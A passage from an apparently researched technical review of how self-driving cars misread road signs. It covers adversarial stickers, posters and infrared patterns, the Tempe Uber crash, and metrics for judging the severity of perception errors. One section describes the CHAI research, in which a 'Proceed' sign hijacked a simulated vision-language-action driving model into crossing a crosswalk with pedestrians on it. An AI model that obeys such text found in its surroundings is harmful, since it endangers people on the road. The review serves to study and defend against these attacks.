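Lu and colleagues attributed the difference to cropping. The original team had cut the sign out of each frame and scaled it to a fixed size before classifying it, which removes much of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to find the sign by itself and usually places its box slightly off, so the pattern falls on a different part of the box each time. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

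Eykholt and colleagues extended their method to the YOLO detector, and by 2022 patterns designed to hide signs worked well against newer detectors. In *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Jia, Lu and colleagues hid a sign from a YOLO v5 detector in 96% of frames during road tests at 20 to 30 km/h.

The early sticker method still fools classifiers at close range. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test of the method on a real 35 limit sign, photographed from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres. Four standard networks read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 cases, and the same networks with hardened training did so in 12. The test provides little evidence about driving, since a car should have read the sign long before coming within five metres of it.

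Early tests on production cars were small. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee altered a 35 mph sign so that two 2016 Tesla models read it as 85, and the cruise control began to speed up the car. Jia and colleagues drove a 2021 car past tampered 40 km/h signs, and its screen did not show the limit. But they tried each attack only once, as Wang and colleagues later pointed out.

### Thirty attacks on four production cars

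Wang and colleagues then carried out the first large-scale test on commercial systems, which they presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They tried published hiding attacks on four production models, using stop signs and speed-limit signs, for a total of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack. They drove each combination three times and counted an attack as successful when the car's display failed to show the sign.

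Of the 30 combinations tested, 28 had no effect. The other two worked every time, both on the same car. The overall success rate was 2/30, or 6.67%, while the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6%.

Three runs are too few to estimate the success rate of any single combination. An attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about 6% of the time, and one that works 40% of the time would succeed in all three equally often. The 28 combinations that failed every run are stronger evidence together, because they add up to 84 drives without a success.

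The 6.67% average doesn't describe any individual driver's risk, because the results differed so much between models. One attack worked on the vulnerable model in all six drives, while none of the tested attacks worked on the other three models. An attacker who wants to make a particular car miss a sign would have to know how that model behaves, but one willing to endanger any passing car only needs a vulnerable model to be common on that road.

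### How a car remembers a sign

Spatial memorization, the car's memory of signs it has already detected, may explain part of the gap between laboratory and road results. Laboratory tests typically measure the share of video frames in which the attack works, so a pattern that hides a sign in nine frames out of ten has a 90% success rate. A car with this memory may need only the remaining frames to detect the sign, which it then remembers.

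Wang and colleagues discovered this design by experimenting on the cars. They let a car detect a real sign, removed it from view before the car reached it, and watched the sign's symbol on the display. If the software used only the current image, the symbol would disappear soon after the sign did. In a car with spatial memorization, the symbol stays on until the car has passed the place where the sign stood.

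Such memory is common in commercial systems, but it does not fully explain the results. One of the four cars showed no memory and still resisted every attack, probably because the patterns did not transfer to its network. The two successful attacks fooled the same car, which did have memory. Memory offers no protection when a pattern hides the sign throughout the approach, because the car never detects the sign in the first place.

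### From segments to a whole approach

Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to define two system-level measures of attack success, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks. They divided the approach to the sign into m segments, and the system has a chance to detect and store the sign in each one.

A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, because one detection is enough to put the real sign in memory. If it succeeds in each segment with probability x, independently of the others, its overall success rate is

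SysHA = x·x·…·x = xᵐ

An appearing attack needs only one success, because the memory then retains the false sign. It fails only if it fails in all m segments, which has probability (1 − x)ᵐ. Its overall success rate is therefore

SysAA = 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each of five segments. Hiding a sign requires success in all five, so it works 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of the time. Making a false sign appear requires success in only one, so it works 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%, of the time. The car's memory of detected signs therefore protects it against hidden signs but makes it more vulnerable to false ones.

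When success differs between segments, the hiding rate is the product of the segments' rates, so a single weak segment can make the whole attack fail. One published hiding attack had an average success rate of 56.8% across the segments of the approach, but only 10.0% in its worst segment. Its system-level rate was 6.6%, averaged over several driving speeds and memory times because both affect how many segments an approach contains.

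The formulas assume that the segments are independent. This is as doubtful here as it is for single video frames, because the network and usually the light stay the same throughout the approach. If the segments are fully correlated, an attack that succeeds in a difficult segment also succeeds in every easier one. The hiding rate then equals the lowest segment rate, and the appearing rate equals the highest. The table compares independence and full correlation for two invented attacks with similar averages.

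| Success in the five segments | Hiding, independent | Hiding, fully correlated | Appearing, independent | Appearing, fully correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% in each | 3% | 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 90%, 80%, 60%, 45%, 10% | 2% | 10% | Over 99% | 90% |

If an attack is equally strong at every distance, its hiding rate could be anywhere from 3% to 50%, depending on whether its success in each segment is independent of the others. The independence assumption matters much less for an uneven attack. The published attack that fell from 56.8% to 6.6% could have reached at most 10.0% under full correlation, because it cannot hide the sign for the whole approach more often than it does in the segment where it is weakest. Most of the fall therefore does not depend on the assumption.

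The formulas also ignore where the car detects the sign. A hiding attack that fails only in the last few metres counts as a failure, yet a car at 50 km/h needs about 32 metres to stop comfortably. If only the first three of five segments lie outside the stopping distance, the attack needs to succeed only in those three. With x = 0.5, its chance of success is then 12.5% instead of 3%. Likewise, detecting a false stop sign in the last segment may come too late to matter.

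### Slow speed, good light and a dashboard symbol

Wang and colleagues drove at only 5 mph (8 km/h) and in good light. At that speed, a detector running at 20 frames a second processes about 270 frames over the last 30 metres before a sign, compared with about 43 at 50 km/h. The cars therefore had many more chances to detect the sign than they would have in traffic, and the attacks might succeed more often at normal speeds. Motion blur and poor light could help or hinder the attacks, since they make both the sign and the attack pattern harder to read.

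The display is also an imperfect guide to what the car would do. A missing symbol has no direct effect on braking if sign recognition only informs the driver, or if the car takes its stop lines from a map. The car may also need more or less evidence to display a sign than to use it in planning.

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks caused a detector to miss its target more than 70% of the time but had no effect on a complete system with tracking, planning and control. In McAfee's test, however, the misread speed limit made the cruise control accelerate.

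Researchers mostly study the car's reaction in simulation, where a failed stop injures no one. In *AdROD* (2026), a simulated car approaches a stop sign that carries adversarial patches. The car starts to brake once its detector has reported the sign in at least three frames within a short time, two of them consecutive. Each run ends in a safe stop before the line, a marginal stop on or slightly beyond it, or a missed stop, in which the car never confirms the sign. These outcomes distinguish late detection from no detection, which a dashboard symbol cannot do. At high speed, one of the two defences tested failed to switch on because the sign appeared in too few frames for it to track.

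### False signs and whether the car stops

The 30 combinations tested on production cars were all hiding attacks, so their low success rate doesn't show how well false signs work. The formulas suggest that false signs should succeed more often, and Ma and colleagues' results also suggest this. They used an image generator to make posters that look like street art or an advertisement but that a detector mistakes for a particular sign.

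The team tested the posters on two production cars from leading brands, driving past ten times in each arrangement on a sunny afternoon. The posters were meant to make the cars detect a 5 km/h speed limit and, on one of the cars, a "Children Crossing" sign. Some posters stood directly ahead and others to the side. After each run, the team moved the car away and made sure its memory had cleared, so that an earlier detection could not count as a new success. An experimenter in the back seat watched the screens and saw the false sign in 97% of runs.

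This rate is much higher than the one Wang and colleagues found, but the two tests used different cars, signs, patterns and kinds of attack. Spatial memorization is one possible reason for the gap. The new posters also transferred between detectors better than three rival versions. In digital tests on eight detectors, their average success rate was 82.7%, against 15.3% to 45.8% for the rivals. On the least susceptible detector, they succeeded 42% of the time.

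Spatial memorization could make up for the attack's weak results in poor light. Outdoors at night, the false stop sign worked in only 47.8% of frames, compared with 85.4% in sunshine. Ma and colleagues argue that a system with spatial memorization would still register the sign every time. With five independent segments, SysAA is 1 − 0.522⁵, or about 96%. Correlation between segments could lower that figure, though probably not by much if the poster works reliably at close range.

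To find out whether a car would stop, Ma and colleagues used CARLA, the driving simulator that Vassilev and colleagues used for their fog and rain tests. In ten runs from random starting positions, the simulated car stopped every time for the new false stop sign and never for any of the three rival versions. The main reason was that the new sign worked from farther away. In a comparison on real video, it worked from as far as 30 metres, while an older pattern worked only from about 15. The older pattern could fool the detector, but too late to change what the car did.

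The braking result came from a simulated car running research software, and on the production cars the team recorded only what appeared on the screen. Together, these results do not show that a production car will brake for such a poster. One of the production cars could not recognise stop signs at all. A car that only displays a false 5 km/h limit will confuse its driver, but one that sets its own speed from the sign could brake hard in fast traffic.

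In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought the poster image contained a real sign of the target type, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. Only 41% thought the image was likely to appear in daily life, so many drivers might find it odd, though few would have any reason to report it.

Filtering out the posters proved difficult. One defence that Ma and colleagues tried cut the attack's success rate to 44%, but it also reduced the detection of genuine signs to 4%. Another still detected 97% of genuine signs but left the attack's success rate at 83%. They think a more promising defence is to make detectors rely more on the lettering, as people do. An attacker would then have to include readable text, so a driver would recognise the poster as a fake sign.

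### Patterns in infrared light

Some attacks use near-infrared light, which many camera sensors detect but drivers cannot see. Some carmakers leave out the filter that would block this light because the filter weakens the camera in the dark. Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, projected infrared patterns onto real signs and filmed them from a car at 10 and 30 km/h, starting 30 metres away.

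The attack worked in 79.8% to 99.4% of frames, depending on the speed and the aim. Attempts to make a stop sign read as a speed limit worked in 96.3% of frames at the lower speed and 84.5% at the higher one. Attempts to hide a sign worked in 79.8% and 85.7%, respectively. Speed had no consistent effect in these figures, and the team could not safely drive faster.

Spatial memorization would lower the hiding rates. If each per-frame rate also held for five independent segments, the system-level rates would be 0.798⁵ and 0.857⁵, or about 32% and 46%. But the errors may be strongly correlated. In one 163-frame video, the false reading flickered only once. Zimmer and colleagues conclude that checking for inconsistent readings over time would help little against such an attack.

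The tests favoured the attacker in two ways. Infrared patterns weaken in bright surroundings, and the light on the signs averaged about 1,000 lux, compared with the 7,000 lux that Ma and colleagues measured on a cloudy day. Zimmer and colleagues also calculated the moving-car rates from cropped frames, the practice that Lu and colleagues had criticised eight years earlier. The Zimmer team used its own camera and openly available models, and states that it tested no carmaker's system. It reported its findings to Mercedes, Tesla, the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye and two sensor makers.

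The proposed countermeasure counts the separate shapes on a sign, because the attack's patterns add many edges that ordinary signs lack. It cut the attack's success rate to about 2% with a stationary camera and to 25.3% from a moving car, where distant signs are too small to analyse well.

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) reports a related method, which places an infrared display in front of real stop and 30 km/h signs. Research classifiers misread both signs at distances from 5 to 20 metres, often as "No Vehicles". This adds to the evidence that infrared can mislead classifiers, but that evidence still doesn't come from a production car.

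### Signs that give instructions

Vision-language-action models may be open to a simpler kind of tampering, because they can read text. The Drive's *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked* describes work by University of California researchers on CHAI, short for Command Hijacking Against Embodied AI. In simulation, a sign with the word "Proceed" made a self-driving model drive through a crosswalk with pedestrians on it. Small changes to the sign's wording and colours turned a failed attempt into a successful one.

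This complicates the advice to make detectors rely more on text. A network that uses the letters S-T-O-P to confirm a stop sign is harder to fool with shapes and colours, but a model gains a new weakness if it treats any words in view as possible instructions. Engineers would have to let the model read signs without obeying all of them, which is difficult because instructions to proceed from road workers and temporary signs may be legitimate.

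An attack pattern can also be placed on the road. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a patch on the road surface stopped a simulated car in all three repetitions. Patches that had not been adjusted for the simulator's lighting failed, so the attack may be harder outdoors, where the light changes throughout the day.

### Tampering outside research

People damage and deface road signs without meaning to fool a neural network. Eykholt and colleagues describe graffiti as a relatively common form of vandalism and show a real city stop sign with paint on it. They designed their own stickers to resemble graffiti because drivers are used to seeing it and take little notice. Ordinary graffiti, like random dirt, is far less effective per square centimetre at fooling a network than a computed pattern, but it is much more common.

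Removing a sign requires no computing, and it endangers human drivers too. In 1996, three teenagers died near Tampa, Florida, when they drove into a junction whose stop sign was down. A jury convicted three people of manslaughter over the missing sign, but an appeal court later overturned the convictions. A self-driving car that relied on its cameras would have had no sign to detect, though one that takes its stop lines from a map might have stopped.

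Deliberate attacks on car software would be hard to count. A car that misses a sign may record nothing unusual, so a successful hiding attack could look like an ordinary missed detection unless an investigator examined the sign or recovered the camera images. An appearing attack leaves more evidence, because the car's log may show a sign where the road authority never put one.

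## How does a perception error become an unsafe manoeuvre?

A missed sign or a false obstacle does no harm until it changes how the car moves. It must first get through tracking, prediction and planning, and most errors do not. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) calculated how much braking or steering each perception error would have required, using errors from two public collections of recorded driving, nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the team's thresholds for a critical error.

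### What each stage does to an error

Tracking can compensate for short detection errors. If a tracker keeps a vehicle for half a second after its last detection, it can cover ten missed frames at 20 frames a second. If it also waits for three detections before it starts a track, it discards most false detections that last only a frame or two. Both rules have drawbacks when an error lasts. Waiting for three detections delays the response to a real object by at least a tenth of a second, and a false object that has gained a track stays in the car's description of the road after the detector stops detecting it. Spatial memorization has the same effect on signs.

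Prediction tends to amplify errors because it multiplies them by time. Suppose the box around a cyclist shifts sideways by 10 centimetres between two updates a tenth of a second apart. If the software treats this error as real movement, it calculates a sideways speed of 1 m/s and predicts that the cyclist will be three metres to the side in three seconds, nearly a full lane away. Averaging over more frames removes most of this jitter, but it also delays the software's response when a cyclist does swerve.

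The effect of a perception error can depend on how close the planner is to switching from one action to another. A one-metre error in the position of a car two lanes away usually changes nothing, but near a switching point, an error of the same size can make the vehicle try to get through a yellow light instead of stopping.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 121 papers on attacks against the sensors of cars, robots and drones. Their survey, *SoK*, gives rules for when an error passes from one stage to the next. It rates each error's continuity across frames as low, medium or high. An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames rates medium at best, but tracking can raise it to high by filling the gaps. An error needs medium continuity to disturb tracking and high continuity to disturb prediction, and in both cases it has to change over time, as the position of a moving object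 does. Where the car combines several sensors, the false reading must outweigh the true ones. Only an error close to the car can cause a collision or hard braking.

An attacker can fire laser pulses at a car's lidar to create a ghost vehicle. Placing one within five metres is difficult with modern sensors, but creating a moving ghost farther away is easier and can still cause unsafe braking. The tracker links the ghost's positions, the prediction stage extends its path until it crosses the car's own, and the planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted conflict.

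These rules come from expert judgement rather than measurement. Two specialists independently drew a graph for each attack and then resolved their differences, and 15 others commented on the results. The rules should also apply to ordinary errors, because the later stages process an accidental false detection in the same way as a planted one.

### Missing the same stop line sixteen times

Braking cannot make up for time lost in the earlier stages. For example, a stop line might first come into view when a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) is 50 metres away. If the software and brakes take 0.5 seconds to respond, the car travels about 7 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at a comfortable 3 m/s² then takes another 32 metres, as in the earlier stop-sign example, for a total of 39 metres. That leaves 11 metres, or about 0.8 seconds, to detect the line. At 20 frames a second, the camera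 records 16 frames in that time, including the one at 50 metres.

Suppose the detector misses the line in 10% of frames. If the misses were independent, the chance of 16 in a row would be 0.1¹⁶, or 10⁻¹⁶, which is negligible. But misses on the road tend to persist. If each miss carries over to the next frame with probability 0.95, the chance rises to 0.1 × 0.95¹⁵, or about 4.6% (one approach in 22), even though the average accuracy is the same.

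| Frames missed | Chance that a miss carries over | Average run of misses | Chance of missing all 16 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 (independent) | 1.4 frames | 4 in a billion |
| 10% | 0.10 (independent) | 1.1 frames | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10% | 0.95 | 20 frames | 4.6% |
| 2.5% | 0.95 | 20 frames | 1.2% |
| 10% | 0.80 | 5 frames | 0.35% |

Cutting the miss rate to a quarter cuts the risk to a quarter, but cutting the average run of misses to a quarter, with the miss rate unchanged, cuts it to about a thirteenth. A detector that misses 30% of frames at random is far safer here than one that misses 2.5% in long runs, although it would score worse on any benchmark that counts missed frames. The 0.95 is an assumption, and on a real approach it would change as the line grows larger in the image.

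The later a car detects the line, the harder it has to brake. At 50 km/h, with the same half-second delay, stopping requires 2.9 m/s² if the car detects the line at 40 metres, 4.2 m/s² at 30 metres, and 7.4 m/s² at 20 metres, which is an emergency stop. At 15 metres the car would need 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver on a dry road. Detecting the line at 15 metres instead of 30, a difference of about a second, therefore turns a firm stop into one the car cannot make.

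### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo with lidar, radar and cameras, detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which left ample time to stop. It was travelling at 44 mph (71 km/h), just under the 45 mph limit. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had classified her.

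| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
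| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal typical of its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of continuing along that lane. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the record of the woman's movement across the road. It treated an unknown object with no history as stationary. No combination of label and goal led it to predict a person walking across the road.

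The software never classified her as a pedestrian because it wasn't designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. If it had consistently classified her as one, it could have used her measured speed to predict that she would cross mid-block. Even with the wrong label, it might have predicted this if it had kept her earlier positions. Radar and lidar had already detected her, so better detection would have made little difference. In the forward camera's video, she becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact.

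At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software detected an emergency, which Uber defined as a need to brake harder than 7 m/s² or to change the braking faster than 5 m/s³ (the jerk limit). It then suppressed all braking for one second. Uber had added this pause, called action suppression, to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The car gave no alert when the pause began. When it ended, the software could no longer avoid the collision within those limits, so by design it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown instead of braking fully to soften the impact.

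Uber relied on the human operator to handle such emergencies. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph. Less than five months earlier, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers in each car to one, Fortune (2019) reported.

The speeds in the data allow a rough estimate of how much each fault mattered. Within its braking and jerk limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop, and it was that far from the woman about 2.2 seconds before the impact. A correct prediction by then would have let it stop without an emergency. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it was about 22 metres away. Even if it had braked immediately within the limits, it would have hit her at about 35 mph, because the jerk limit made the braking build up slowly. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted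 later, the impact speed would have been about 24 mph. These estimates ignore brake delays and the woman's movement, but they suggest that the loss of her motion history mattered more than the one-second delay.

Uber changed both parts of the design so that the software kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed and no longer suppressed braking. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through the new version. Uber reported that this version would have classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This was Uber's own simulation of a crash that its engineers already knew in detail. Uber also said that ending the suppression had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

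### Phantom braking

The false alarms that worried Uber are also dangerous. They can make a car brake sharply for an obstacle, sign or conflict that does not exist, which drivers call phantom braking. The main danger is a rear-end collision. If a car brakes to a halt from 50 km/h, a driver following at the same speed who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid hitting it. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents with its test cars in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not attribute any of these to needless braking, but they help explain why a developer would worry about it.

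False detections are only one cause of unsafe manoeuvres. The software may detect a parked car correctly but place it half a metre too far into the lane, or predict that a vehicle in the next lane will cut in when it is only drifting towards the line. Both vehicles are real, so a test that counts false detections would miss these errors.

Kaul and colleagues measure missed and false detections differently because they do different kinds of damage. For a missed object, they take the highest deceleration the car would have needed at any moment during the miss. For a false one, they add up the speed the car would have lost. In both cases the calculation starts from the braking needed in each frame, which for a false object is

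a = (v − v₀)² / (2(R − (v − v₀)t))

where v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed of the false object, R the distance to it and t the reaction time. A car at 8 m/s with a stationary phantom 25 metres ahead and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds needs 64 / (2 × 22.6), or about 1.4 m/s². Multiplying the average braking by the duration of the error gives the total loss of speed.

In one nuScenes recording, a tracker reported a phantom object 20 to 25 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. The braking needed in any single frame never exceeded 1.6 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice. Over the whole period, it would have reduced speed by 7.2 m/s (26 km/h), almost enough to stop a car travelling at about 8 m/s. Waiting for several detections before braking filters out brief false detections but not long ones like this, just as a second look does not help when the detector misses an object for many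 frames in a row.

In a recording from Argoverse 2, another system missed a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds, and the braking demand peaked at only 2.4 m/s². This figure understates the danger because the recorded car slowed and stopped anyway, which reduced the demand to zero. A car that depended on the failing detector would have kept going. This is the main weakness of any score based on recorded driving, and Kaul and colleagues say their measures cannot replace closed-loop tests.

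### Scoring an error by its effect on the plan

Another way to weigh errors is to run a planner twice, once with the real objects and once with the detected ones, and compare the results. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed the best-known score of this kind, the planning KL-divergence, or PKL:

PKL(A) = Σ D_KL( p(x_{t+Δ} | o*) ‖ p(x_{t+Δ} | A(s)) ), summed over Δ from 0.25 to 4 seconds

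Here s is the sensor data, A(s) is the set of objects that detector A finds in it, and o* is the set of objects really there. The planner is a neural network trained on more than 1.2 million recorded trajectories. It divides the surroundings into squares 0.3 metres wide and gives the probability p that the car will be in each square at each moment up to four seconds ahead. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when they match, so a perfect detector scores zero.

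Suppose the planner assigns a 90% probability to stopping and 10% to driving on when it is given the actual objects in the scene. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the probabilities shift to 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), about 1.15. If it misses a distant parked car and they shift only to 88% and 12%, the divergence is about 0.002. A recall score would count each error as one missed object.

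PKL penalised missed vehicles more when they were close or moving fast, although nobody had programmed it to. The team also showed people scenes in which PKL and a standard detection score ranked the severity of errors differently, and people agreed with PKL's ranking 79% of the time. This shows that PKL usually matches human intuition, but not that it predicts crashes.

PKL depends on the planner, so the same detector can get different scores from different planners. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises comparing scores only within one planner, and only after verifying that planner. The position that Philion and colleagues' planner rated most likely was, on average, 1.27 metres from where the car actually went. PKL also requires a planner that outputs probabilities, and *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) avoids KL-based scores for this reason.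 If a planner always outputs a single path, two different paths do not overlap and the divergence is infinite, unless the paths are first blurred, as in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021).

A deeper problem is that PKL measures how much an error changes the car's plan, not how much harm the change could cause. An error that makes the car needlessly cautious can score as badly as one that sends it into a pedestrian. The method also assumes that other road users do not react to the car during the four seconds. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) reports that researchers summarise the results over a whole dataset, usually by the mean and median. A detector that fails disastrously in a few scenes can therefore still have an excellent median.

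The original version also cannot measure errors in recognising traffic lights or stop signs, because its planner does not receive them. The planner receives the detected objects and three map layers, which show pedestrian crossings, walkways and car parks. A detector that mistook every red light for green would therefore score no worse.

*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea while the car is driving. The system first examines the whole image at low resolution, then tests the planner by inserting an imaginary object at one position after another. Wherever the object would change the planned action, the system checks that part of the image again at high resolution. It also rechecks the detections that justify the current action, since a false detection may be the only reason the car is braking. On three driving datasets, the method chose the same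 action as a full high-resolution search in about 98% of frames, while processing about a quarter of the pixels. The high-resolution detector is the reference for this comparison, so an object that it also misses does not count as an error.

### Modelling the errors instead of the camera

To find out how often errors end in a crash, engineers need far more driving than they can record. Simulating every camera image is slow, and the images may not cause the same mistakes as real ones. A perception error model avoids the images altogether. It takes the true state of the simulated world and adds errors with realistic statistics:

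perceived world = real world + error, or PEM(W) = W + ε

The planner then receives this altered description as if perception had produced it. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* gives examples in which such a model reproduced collisions caused by a lidar detector's errors. These collisions did not occur when the planner received the true positions. *EMPERROR* (2024) tests a planner trained by imitation on varied error patterns generated by a neural network.

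The model is useful only if its errors last as long as real ones. In the stop-line example, a model that had the correct 10% miss rate but treated misses as independent from frame to frame would put the simulated car's risk at 10⁻¹⁶ instead of 4.6%.

Two control-theory papers from 2025 use error models to prove results rather than relying on simulations alone. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider a car that follows another at a set distance. Its perception switches randomly between "detected" and "missed" according to a Markov chain, and random noise affects every measurement. The car cannot correct its distance while the vehicle ahead is missed, so the question is whether it can correct enough while the vehicle is detected.

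The answer is yes if, for both states i, it is possible to find a positive definite matrix Pᵢ that satisfies

AᵢᵀPᵢ + PᵢAᵢ + Σⱼ qᵢⱼPⱼ < 0

Let x be the car's deviation from the desired distance and speed. The matrix Aᵢ describes how x changes under the controller in perception state i, and qᵢⱼ is the rate of switching from state i to state j. The quantity xᵀPᵢx measures the size of the deviation as a single number. The first two terms give the change in this measure while perception stays in one state, and the sum adds the effect of switching. If the total is negative, large deviations shrink on average, and the mean squared deviation stays below a fixed bound. A car that fails this condition may still be stable, and a car that meets it may still collide in a particular run, because the bound applies only to the average.

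The team tested its controller in simulation against three common types: the intelligent driver model (a standard car-following formula), a rule-based controller and a learning-based one. When misses lasted a quarter of a second on average and took up about 11% of the time, all four kept the distance under control. When misses took up about 43% of the time and the car ahead kept changing speed, the new controller still did so, but the other three became unstable, with collisions at around four and seven seconds.

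*Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to errors with a constant bias, such as a distance that always reads slightly short. Noise and bias limit how accurately the car holds its distance, while stability depends on the controller and on the probabilities of switching between detection and a miss. In 200 simulated runs with misses about 40% of the time, the intelligent driver model again produced potential collisions, but the new controllers did not.

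Both papers make assumptions that favour the new controllers. The controller switches to a different rule during a miss, so it must detect that a miss is happening, whereas a real detector that misses a vehicle often reports an empty lane. The simulated car still receives an estimate of the other vehicle's relative speed during a miss. The designers know the switching rates in advance, although these may vary with weather, traffic and light, according to the first paper. In the second paper's test, the average miss lasts only about 0.03 seconds. The proofs therefore apply to a car that briefly loses track of a vehicle it is already following, not to one that never detects a stop line.

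### Where on the road a failure costs most

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) models years of driving rather than a single manoeuvre. It divides driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, fast or slow, and braking for a hazard or not. It uses recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads to estimate how often cars move between these states. In each braking state, perception may overlook the hazard or detect it late, and the driving policy (the planner and its safety monitors) may respond wrongly.

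With a 1 in 1,000 chance of overlooking each hazard, the probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours of driving was about 0.1%, and of a minor one about 0.12%. The team then let perception fail in one driving state at a time. Failures raised the risk of a serious accident most in fast driving between intersections, followed by fast driving at intersections. At low speed, failures were worse at intersections than between them.

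The ranking largely reflects how often cars brake in each place, because the model uses the same failure probability everywhere. It does not show that intersections are easier for a camera. In the recordings, cars went from fast cruising to braking 2,870 times between intersections and only twice within one. The model's only type of hazard is a need to brake, and it does not include red lights or treat crossing traffic separately. It counts any accident below 15 m/s (54 km/h) as minor, based on injuries to people inside cars, but a car that hit a pedestrian at 50 km/h would do far more than minor harm.

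Failures of the driving policy had a much larger effect. With perfect perception and a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the probability of a serious accident over the same period was 1.2%, and the probability of a minor one was just over 2%. Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is very sensitive to the reliability of the driving policy. They acknowledge, however, that the two inputs are different kinds of number, since the perception figure is a probability per hazard and the policy figure is a rate over time. They also say their perception failure probabilities are likely to be very optimistic.

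That optimism affects the conclusion. In the final set of experiments, the policy failed up to 1,000 times more often after a late detection than after a timely one, but this hardly changed the result because perception missed at most one hazard in 10,000. If it missed one in 100, and the policy failed at a rate of 10⁻³ after late detections and 10⁻⁵ after timely ones, late and timely detections would lead to about the same number of accidents. At the 4.6% rate from the stop-line example, late detections would cause most of the accidents.

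## How should a car decide when to enter an intersection?

Deciding when to enter an intersection is difficult even with perfect perception, because a car that stops halfway across is left in the path of other traffic. Human drivers find it hard too. Priority mistakes caused 17.6% of car accidents in Germany in 2019, more than following too closely (16.1%) or driving at an unsuitable speed (10.8%), according to Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*.

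### Stop or go at a yellow light

A car is approaching a green light at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) when the light turns yellow. If the car takes one second to respond and then brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², it needs 14 + 32 = 46 metres to stop. If it keeps its speed, it covers 42 metres during a three-second yellow. The car is five metres long and the junction is 15 metres across, so the car has to travel 20 metres past the stop line to clear the junction. It can do so before red only if it is within about 22 metres of the line when the yellow begins.

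Between 22 and 46 metres, the car can neither stop comfortably nor clear the junction in time. Traffic engineers call this stretch the dilemma zone, an idea that *VISTA-DZ* (2026) dates to 1960.

The size of the zone depends heavily on the law. Where a car may enter on yellow, as in many US states, it only has to cross the stop line before red. It can do this from up to 42 metres away, which shrinks the zone to about 4 metres. The car may still be in the intersection for up to 1.4 seconds after its light turns red, so engineers often hold every direction at red briefly.

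| Yellow | Response delay | Distance needed to stop | Can clear before red from within | Dilemma zone | Can enter before red from within | Dilemma zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1 s | 46 m | 22 m | 24 m | 42 m | 4 m |
| 3 s | 0.5 s | 39 m | 22 m | 17 m | 42 m | None |
| 4 s | 1 s | 46 m | 36 m | 10 m | 56 m | None |

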